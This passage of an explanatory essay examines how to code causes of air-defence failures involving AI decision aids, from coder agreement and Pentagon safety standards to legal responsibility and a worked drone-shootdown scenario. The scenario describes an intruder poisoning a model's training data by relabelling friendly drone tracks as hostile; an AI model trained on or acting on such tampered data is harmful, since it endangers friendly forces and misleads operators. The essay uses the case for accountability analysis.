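A good overall score can hide disagreement about individual codes. In *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system* (O'Connor, Walliser and Philips, 2010), 22 military officers coded an aviation incident with an average kappa of 0.75, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect. Yet of the codes that any officer selected as a cause, at least half the officers agreed on only 22.5 percent. *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* also found low agreement among both controllers and human-factors specialists in military air traffic control.

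By contrast, Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) concluded in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* that the original version of the scheme is reliable. Two of the scheme's developers were among the researchers, but the study's design probably influenced the result more. The 125 participants labelled causal factors that the researchers had already picked out, whereas O'Connor's aviators had to read an account and identify the causes themselves. Much of the disagreement may therefore arise when people identify causes, before they choose labels.

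Burnham (2017), in a letter to the editor about a review of such studies, reports that some found acceptable agreement and others did not. Possible reasons include untrained coders, altered versions of the scheme and small numbers of accidents.

Results for AI incidents are similarly mixed. Jiao and colleagues had pairs of coders independently classify 150 of their incidents. Agreement on the type of failure was 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. By the usual convention, that is barely high enough to support tentative conclusions, and they treat their findings on failures as provisional. Coders found it especially hard to distinguish improper from malicious use, a problem similar to telling a human-interface failure from an adversarial one.

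*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) reported much better agreement. Engineers sorted faults in a working AI service into four concrete root causes, including infrastructure and model configuration, using a rulebook that two people had refined on a pilot sample. When the team recoded 31 of the 156 incidents, kappa was 0.89. A short list of categories with written rules seems to help, but a server fault is also easier to label than a captain's decision.

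Coders still disagree when they can use any number of open-ended tags. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three people tagged five AI incidents, and on average their tags overlapped by 0.71, where 1 would mean identical sets. ChatGPT's overlap with the human coders was only about 0.55, although newer models may do better.

For air defence, the boundary between operational and human-interface causes will probably be the hardest to draw. The Patriot crew's trust in the "missile" label before the Tornado shootdown could be coded as either. One workable rule is to ask whether another crew with the same training would probably have done the same. If so, the coder marks the training as an operational cause, and adds a human-interface cause only if there is evidence about how this crew and its equipment interacted.

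Coders can agree perfectly on a code and still be wrong, just as several people on the Vincennes wrongly agreed that the airliner was descending. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, found that better definitions and examples reduce the variation between coders but do not remove it. They add that some facts cannot be recovered, for instance because nobody kept the logs.

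### Rules for coding a case

The first rule is to code each link in the causal chain instead of the accident as a whole. Iran and Canada agreed on much of what happened to Flight 752 but explained it differently because they emphasised different links. Coding each link would not settle their dispute, but it would show which links they disagree about. Links that arose before the engagement, such as training, design or an airport left open, need a separate category because they fit none of the four functions.

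The classification should allow each link several causes. Jiao and colleagues allow one primary failure per incident, which makes the totals add up but discards information. In one of their examples, a school's AI weapons detector mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. They code this as a reliability failure of the system. They record the lack of any human check before the armed response in their notes but not in their counts, although it is the part of the case most relevant to a missile battery.

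Because each link can have several causes, the codes will outnumber the cases. Analysts should therefore report the share of cases in which a cause appears, not its share of all the codes. They should also require evidence for each cause, or coders will list every plausible cause, as the students did.

A separate vocabulary for symptoms makes it easier to keep them apart from causes. The car industry has one that describes a function as absent, partial, degraded, intermittent, unintended, excessive or delayed, without implying a cause. *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems* (Campean, Yildirim and colleagues, 2024) adapts this vocabulary for systems containing AI and adds "early", partly so that different teams will classify the same event the same way.

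Under the same industry guidance, if a function receives a wrong input, the failure belongs to the function before it. The second missile fired at Flight 752 then no longer counts as a kill assessment failure, because the assessment was correct but relied on a wrong identification. That leaves the 1991 Patriot claims as the only case of failed kill assessment.

The classification needs separate confidence entries for a fault and its effect, because it can be certain that a fault existed but uncertain what effect it had. For the Gettysburg, the table applies Pittaras and McGregor's "known" and "potential" labels to both.

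| Link | Function and symptom | Cause | Did it happen? | Did it contribute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFF replies not attached to the right tracks | Sense: partial | Operational (link) | Known | Potential |
| Watch team unaware that IFF was failing | Communicate: absent | Operational (procedure), human-interface | Known | Known |
| Crew believed all friendly jets had landed | Communicate: partial | Operational (procedure) | Known | Known |
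| Operator's report of a friendly jet stuck in the computer | Communicate: absent | Operational (equipment) | Potential | Potential |
| Order to cease fire almost five minutes late | Engage: delayed | Human-interface or operational | Known | Potential, for the second shot |

The shots do not have their own row because the crew was acting on an identification that was already wrong. The record should name the source for each entry, since the Navy's summary omits the equipment faults. If the Navy later establishes which fault affected the two jets, an analyst can change that fault's entry from "potential" to "known" without reclassifying the accident.

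## From the cause of a failure to responsibility for it

Deciding who is responsible for the Gettysburg's failures requires finding out who had a duty at each link and whether they neglected it, which coding the failures link by link does not establish. For example, software that loses IFF replies can help cause a shootdown, but software cannot be held responsible, and its engineers may have built exactly what the Navy ordered.

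### Four meanings of "responsible"

Arguments about accidents often go wrong because people change what they mean by "responsible" partway through. Following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) separate four senses of the word in *What's my role?*. The table applies these senses to a Patriot battery's 2003 shootdown of a Tornado aircraft, which did not involve machine learning.

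| Sense | Meaning | In the Tornado case |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Helping to bring the event about | The crew that fired, the broad missile criteria and the jet's faulty IFF |
| Role | Having a duty that comes with a job | Whoever had the job of loading the battery's Mode 1 codes |
| Moral | Deserving blame or praise | Doubtful for the crew, who did what instructors had taught them |
| Legal | Owing compensation, or facing a court order or punishment | Depends on the applicable law, which a finding about causes does not settle |

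Causing harm is usually necessary for moral blame, but it is not enough. Legal responsibility can exist without causation, as when an employer owes compensation for something an employee did. The two parts of moral responsibility are having to account for an outcome and having contributed to it voluntarily. A captain may have to account for a technician's mistake that the captain could not have known about.

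Ryan and colleagues write each claim in the form "Actor A is responsible for occurrence O". The occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission, and an asterisk marks anything done by an AI-based system. An analyst might write that a battle management aid is causally responsible for labelling a drone hostile*, and that a test office is role-responsible for not retesting the aid. Including omissions is useful because they were some of the worst failures, such as leaving a time limit out of the warning before the Dhahran attack.

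### Whose duties each cause brings into question

Each of the four causes suggests whom to question first.

| Cause | Whose duties | What to ask them |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | Maintainer, commander, approving official | Did anyone know about the fault? Were the procedures workable? Who accepted the risk? |
| Machine-learning | Developer, data supplier, tester, approving official | Did the data match the intended use? Did the tests include unfamiliar objects? Did anyone approve a use that the tests did not cover? |
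| Adversarial | The attacker or insider, then the developer, maintainer and commander | Was the attack foreseeable? Were the usual protections working? |
| Human-interface | Crew, commander, display designer, tester | What could the crew see, and for how long? What had instructors taught them? |

To prove that someone was at fault, an investigator also needs evidence that the person had a duty, fell short of it, and could have done better with what they knew at the time. A launcher part may break even though the maintainer replaced every part on schedule. A model may misidentify a new missile because no recording of it existed. A crew may misread a display that most crews would misread.

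An enemy can cause a failure without doing anything wrong, because the law of war permits decoys and other ruses. It prohibits killing people by pretending to be a civilian, so sending an airliner's transponder code from an attack drone may well be unlawful, but waiting for fog before attacking is not. An unlawful attack still does not excuse a defender who ignored a known weakness.

People can often defend themselves by showing that they took reasonable care. Ryan and colleagues explain that courts may compare an engineer's conduct with industry standards and published guidance. There is little agreement on good practice in machine learning, so carelessness is harder to prove, but a careful developer also has more difficulty showing due diligence.

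Large projects also have what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a result that it is hard to determine, even in principle, who is responsible for it. Thompson proposed creating separate oversight bodies and giving conflicting duties to different organisations. In air defence, this would mean that an office under pressure to deliver a software update should not also decide whether the update has passed its tests.

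### Grading software by its control over a hazard

The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* assigns some of these duties before a failure occurs. Slides from NDIA, a US defence industry association, list the eight steps of the standard's process. Engineers identify hazards, assess and reduce the risks, and verify the reduction. Someone must then accept the remaining risk and document that decision.

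For software, the standard sets a level of rigour based on the severity of a possible accident and how much control the software has. The levels run from 1, the most demanding, to 5, which requires no safety work. The table shows the levels that apply when a failure could kill someone.

| Category | Software's control over the hazard | Air defence example | Required rigour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Nothing can intervene in time | A gun fires before anyone can react | 1: analyse requirements, architecture, design and code |
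| Semi-autonomous | An independent safeguard has time to intervene | A battery fires unless the crew vetoes the shot | 1: the same |
| Redundant | Someone must complete the command, and there are several independent safeguards | An aid recommends a shot, and a crew with its own evidence must approve it | 2: no code analysis |
| Influential | It informs decisions, but avoiding an accident does not depend on the operator's response | An aid sorts old tracks for later review | 3: requirements and architecture only |
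| No safety impact | None | Software plans the crew's leave | 5: none |

Levels 1 to 3 also require in-depth safety testing. The difference between levels 1 and 2 explains why, as Nagy and Miller described, adding a human can remove the need for a detailed code check.

A crew that sees only the aid's label has no independent evidence, so its approval is a weak safeguard. If a developer relies on that approval anyway, the software gets less scrutiny and the operator takes on a risk they cannot control.

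The current edition, the U.S. Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), defers to other Pentagon instructions on who may accept a risk. Under a 2020 instruction, the service's top acquisition executive may accept High risks, the executive in charge of a group of programmes may accept Serious ones, and the programme manager may accept Medium and Low ones. Skipping required software analysis also counts as a risk, which is High at level 1.

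A signed risk acceptance shows that an official knew about the risk and had the authority to take it, but not that taking it was reasonable. Such a record might have shown who, if anyone, had accepted the known fault behind the Tornado shootdown.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Its latest public version (Department of Defense, 2023) replaced one from 2012. On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline was 3 September, but on 16 September *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) still cited the 2023 version. No replacement is publicly known as of December 2026.

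Under the directive, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if the operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. A battery that fires unless the crew vetoes the shot is therefore autonomous, and one that waits for approval is semi-autonomous. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that these definitions need an update and that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

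Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. But the directive exempts weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and their targets are equipment, not people. It also exempts semi-autonomous weapons. Much of air and missile defence therefore needs no senior review, although the directive's other duties still apply.

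| Duty | Who has it | An earlier failure it might have addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Retest after software changes, and watch for changes in the conditions of use | The service that owns the system, with Pentagon test officials | Patriot batteries running far longer than their designers expected |
| Make clear what the system will do and what the operator must do | The service that designs the system | A launcher firing when a commander only wanted it ready |
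| Teach crews the system's limits and certify their training | The service | Patriot crews trained to trust a "missile" label |
| Use the system as its design, testing and training allow | Regional and other top-level commanders | A mobile system defending one place for over 100 hours |

(All these failures predate the directive and involved rule-based software.)

The directive covers only weapons, so it may not apply to a stand-alone battle management aid. Its definition of "semi-autonomous" clearly covers functions such as identifying and ranking targets when the aid is part of a weapon, but it is less clear whether the directive covers separate software that advises several units. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House proposal that would help close this gap by requiring guidelines for AI that recommends engagements.

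The directive's definition of "failure" lists causes similar to the four that Cruz and colleagues proposed. It includes human error, faulty human-machine interaction, malfunctions, communications problems, coding errors and several kinds of enemy action. It does not mention bad training data, and the nearest entry, "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", suggests bad luck even where a developer could have collected better data.

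In a statement to NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official gave a misleading summary of the directive. The official said it maintains that a human operator has always been in the loop. It actually requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and expressly provides for weapons that fire without an operator's approval. The official also said that responsibility for lawful use "rests with the human operator and the chain of command", which leaves out the testers and acquisition officials who have duties under the directive.

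Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to concerns about accountability and other risks. In June 2026 Senator Ruben Gallego warned that a hurried revision with weaker safeguards could lead to friendly-fire incidents, which foreign adversaries might deliberately trigger. If the Pentagon removes a duty to retest, an untested update could cause the same accident without anyone breaking a rule.

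### Inquiries, trials and compensation

Different bodies investigate an accident for different purposes. A military safety inquiry tries to prevent a repeat. US safety investigators can promise witnesses that commanders will not use their statements to discipline them, which makes it easier for an operator to admit ignoring a warning. The armed forces keep those statements confidential, so the public and the victims' families may never see the most candid evidence.

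A separate legal investigation gathers evidence that commanders and courts can use. Its witnesses have more reason to be guarded, and its report is usually the one outsiders can read.

A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that a particular person committed a particular offence, and such proof is seldom available when a failure has many contributors. In 1994, in an incident that did not involve machine learning, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The only person to face a court martial was an officer who had supervised controllers on a radar aircraft, and the court acquitted him. Removing a commander is much easier, because superiors need only lose confidence in that person.

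A state can be responsible under international law even if no guilty individual is identified. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders. Iran's claim that an operator fired without permission might therefore help that operator's superiors, but it would not by itself clear Iran in the proceedings over Flight 752. The other governments still have to show that Iran breached a particular obligation.

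### Suing the manufacturer

Relatives of people who died on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the US government and several companies that helped build Aegis, claiming that the system's design was defective. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected the claims against both. US law bars claims against the government arising from combat in wartime, and the court held that the bar applied even though Congress had not declared war.

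The companies benefited from the same reasoning. The court held that in combat, armed forces owe no duty of reasonable care to the people they fire at, even if they mistake an airliner for a fighter. Allowing a lawsuit against the weapon's makers would have created such a duty indirectly. The court therefore never decided whether Aegis was defective, so its ruling is not evidence for the Navy's view that the system performed well or against Ding's criticism of the displays.

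Manufacturers also have a defence outside combat. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a helicopter's escape hatch, the US Supreme Court protected a military contractor from a claim over a design defect if three conditions hold:

- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment met them.
- The contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

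The government contractor defence may fit learned models less well than it fits hardware such as hatches. An official can approve a required accuracy of 98 percent, but nobody specifies the rule that the model learns. To use the defence, a supplier that knows its model fails in light fog would also have to tell the government.

Recent US policy gives suppliers less control over how the military uses their models. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a 2026 Pentagon order requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the June memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit government use, and it places accountability for AI within the military chain of command. A supplier that cannot refuse an unsuitable use has a good argument that the commander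 should answer for that use, but this does not excuse the supplier for hiding a known defect.

### The argument that nobody is responsible

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People deserve blame only for what they could foresee and control. A learning machine's behaviour comes from data and experience, so its makers and operators may be unable to foresee or control it, and if they can't, nobody can fairly be blamed for the harm it causes.

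Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, applied this to autonomous weapons in 2007. He considered the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine, and argued that none of them could fairly be blamed if the weapon killed people in a war crime. Since he thought a just war requires someone to be responsible for such deaths, he concluded that using these weapons would be unethical.

One objection is that people can foresee a type of error without foreseeing each instance. The developers of a camera model can't know which drones it will miss, but a test in fog can show that it will miss many in those conditions. Whoever puts the model into service after seeing that result has knowingly taken a risk. Marcus Schulzke, a political scientist, argued in 2013 that developers and the civilian and military leaders who decide how to use such weapons share responsibility for what the weapons do.

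Ryan and colleagues think organisations can prevent some of these gaps by checking in advance for duties that are unassigned, duplicated or not communicated. They discuss the philosopher Lauritz Munch's suggestion that a gap may be welcome because it spares people unfair blame. They reject leaving gaps alone, because an organisation that does not know who did what will struggle to learn from an accident.

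Part of Matthias's argument holds despite these replies. Even if everyone takes reasonable care, a model may still fail in a way that nobody could have expected. No individual then deserves blame, as with an unforeseeable fault in a conventional radar, but a state can still compensate the victims. The responsibility gap also seems narrower for air defence aids than for Sparrow's weapons, because most aids advise a crew that makes the final decision, although this arrangement creates a different danger.

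### The argument that the nearest operator takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this danger the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, the person nearest the controls may absorb the blame, which protects the system's makers and its reputation. Her 2019 paper discusses the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, in which operators had limited control over much of what happened.

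A civilian accident involving a learned model partly supports her argument. In 2018 an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, a case that Ryan and colleagues use to demonstrate their method. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was looking away from the road, however, so she was not merely a scapegoat. US accident investigators criticised both her and the company's safety practices.

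The air defence cases are also mixed. The Army board's call for a reprimand after the F/A-18 shootdown and the launcher commander's prison sentence over Flight 752 both fit Elish's argument, but the absence of disciplinary action over the Vincennes does not. The blame placed on the Gettysburg's captain is harder to interpret, because armed forces make captains answerable for their ships to give them a reason to check on everyone else.

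Operators can also be at fault. If Iran's account is true, the operator who shot down Flight 752 broke a clear rule, and calling that person a crumple zone would excuse too much. Elish's argument is strongest where an operator had formal authority but no real chance to use it. Oliverio reports that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, made this point to US lawmakers in September 2026, telling them that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control."

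The two arguments are compatible. Ryan and colleagues suggest that when developers are hard to hold responsible, the operator can become a "liability sink" for the results. The operator is then blamed undeservedly because the developers lacked a duty.

### Eight seconds

Suppose a missile battery guards an airfield. Its decision aid uses a learned model to label tracks, and an operator must approve every shot. On Monday a technician installs version 4.2 of the software. On Wednesday a friendly surveillance drone returns from patrol, and the aid labels it hostile with 97 percent confidence. The operator approves the shot eight seconds later, and the interceptor destroys the drone.

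The first report states only that an operator fired on a friendly aircraft after looking briefly at the screen. This suggests a human-interface failure, with only the operator to question. Investigators then obtain more evidence, one piece at a time.

| New evidence | What it shows | Cause it points to | Whose duties come into question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | The drone sent a valid IFF reply and the aid received it, but still output "hostile" | Machine-learning | Developer |
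| Model version | Version 4.1 labels the same data "friendly"; officials released 4.2 after tests that included no friendly drones | Machine-learning and operational | Tester, approving official |
| Training data | Someone using a former employee's account relabelled 300 friendly drone tracks as hostile | Adversarial | The intruder; the data supplier, which left the account open; the developer, which did not check the labels |
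| Display | The main screen showed the label but not the IFF reply, which took six seconds to find in a menu | Human-interface | Display designer, tester |
| Orders | Operators had ten seconds to approve or reject any "hostile" label | Operational | Commander |

The technician installed the file that the programme office had sent, so nothing suggests that the technician was at fault. If the battery's file had differed from the approved one, the technician would have been among the first people to question.

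The display and the order matter most for judging the operator. If it takes two seconds to read the label, six to find the IFF reply and three to compare them, a proper check takes 11 seconds, and no operator could have completed it in the 10 seconds the order allowed.

Yet there was no need to hurry. The drone was 6 kilometres away and flying at 40 metres a second, and the battery could safely intercept it as close as 2 kilometres. With the 8-second equipment delay and the interceptor speed used for the ship earlier, the operator had

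$\dfrac{6{,}000 - 2{,}000}{40} - \dfrac{2{,}000}{1{,}700} - 8 \approx 91 \text{ seconds}$

The commander had applied a time limit meant for fast missiles to a slow drone. That looks like poor judgement, but the commander may have inherited the order from headquarters, or may not have known that the update had moved the IFF reply to a menu. Investigators would need to see earlier orders and the release notes for version 4.2.

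Small changes in the evidence would reverse the judgement about the operator. Approving the shot would be hard to defend if the main screen had shown the valid IFF reply beside the label, and just as hard to defend if the order had required a call to headquarters before firing at a slow drone. The aid's error and the eight seconds would be the same in both cases.

The display also casts doubt on the aid's safety grade. Suppose the developer placed the aid in the "redundant" category because an operator had to approve each shot. The operator had time to consult only the aid's own label, so the approval was not an independent safeguard. The software should probably have received the more demanding analysis, and the official who accepted the lower grade should explain why. Code analysis alone might not have found the altered labels, but a check of the data's editing history could have.

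Investigators can test whether other trained operators would have done the same by showing them the display under the same order. If 18 out of 20 approve the shot, the case for punishing the original operator is weak. The two who reject it would still be worth interviewing, because they may have noticed something that instructors could teach.

The operator's approval remains a cause in every version where the drone is lost, because the battery could not fire without it. A criminal case would be strongest against the intruder, if anyone can identify them. The government might have a contract claim against the data supplier, and the commander might face an administrative penalty. If the aircraft had been a foreign airliner, the state could also face claims from other governments. Families who sued the aid's makers in a US court would probably have to overcome *Koohi*.

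Even this much analysis requires someone to keep and share records. A draft defence bill from the House Armed Services Committee would create a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. If another battery had reported on Tuesday that version 4.2 had mislabelled a friendly drone, the officials who received the report would have had to explain why the software was still running on Wednesday.
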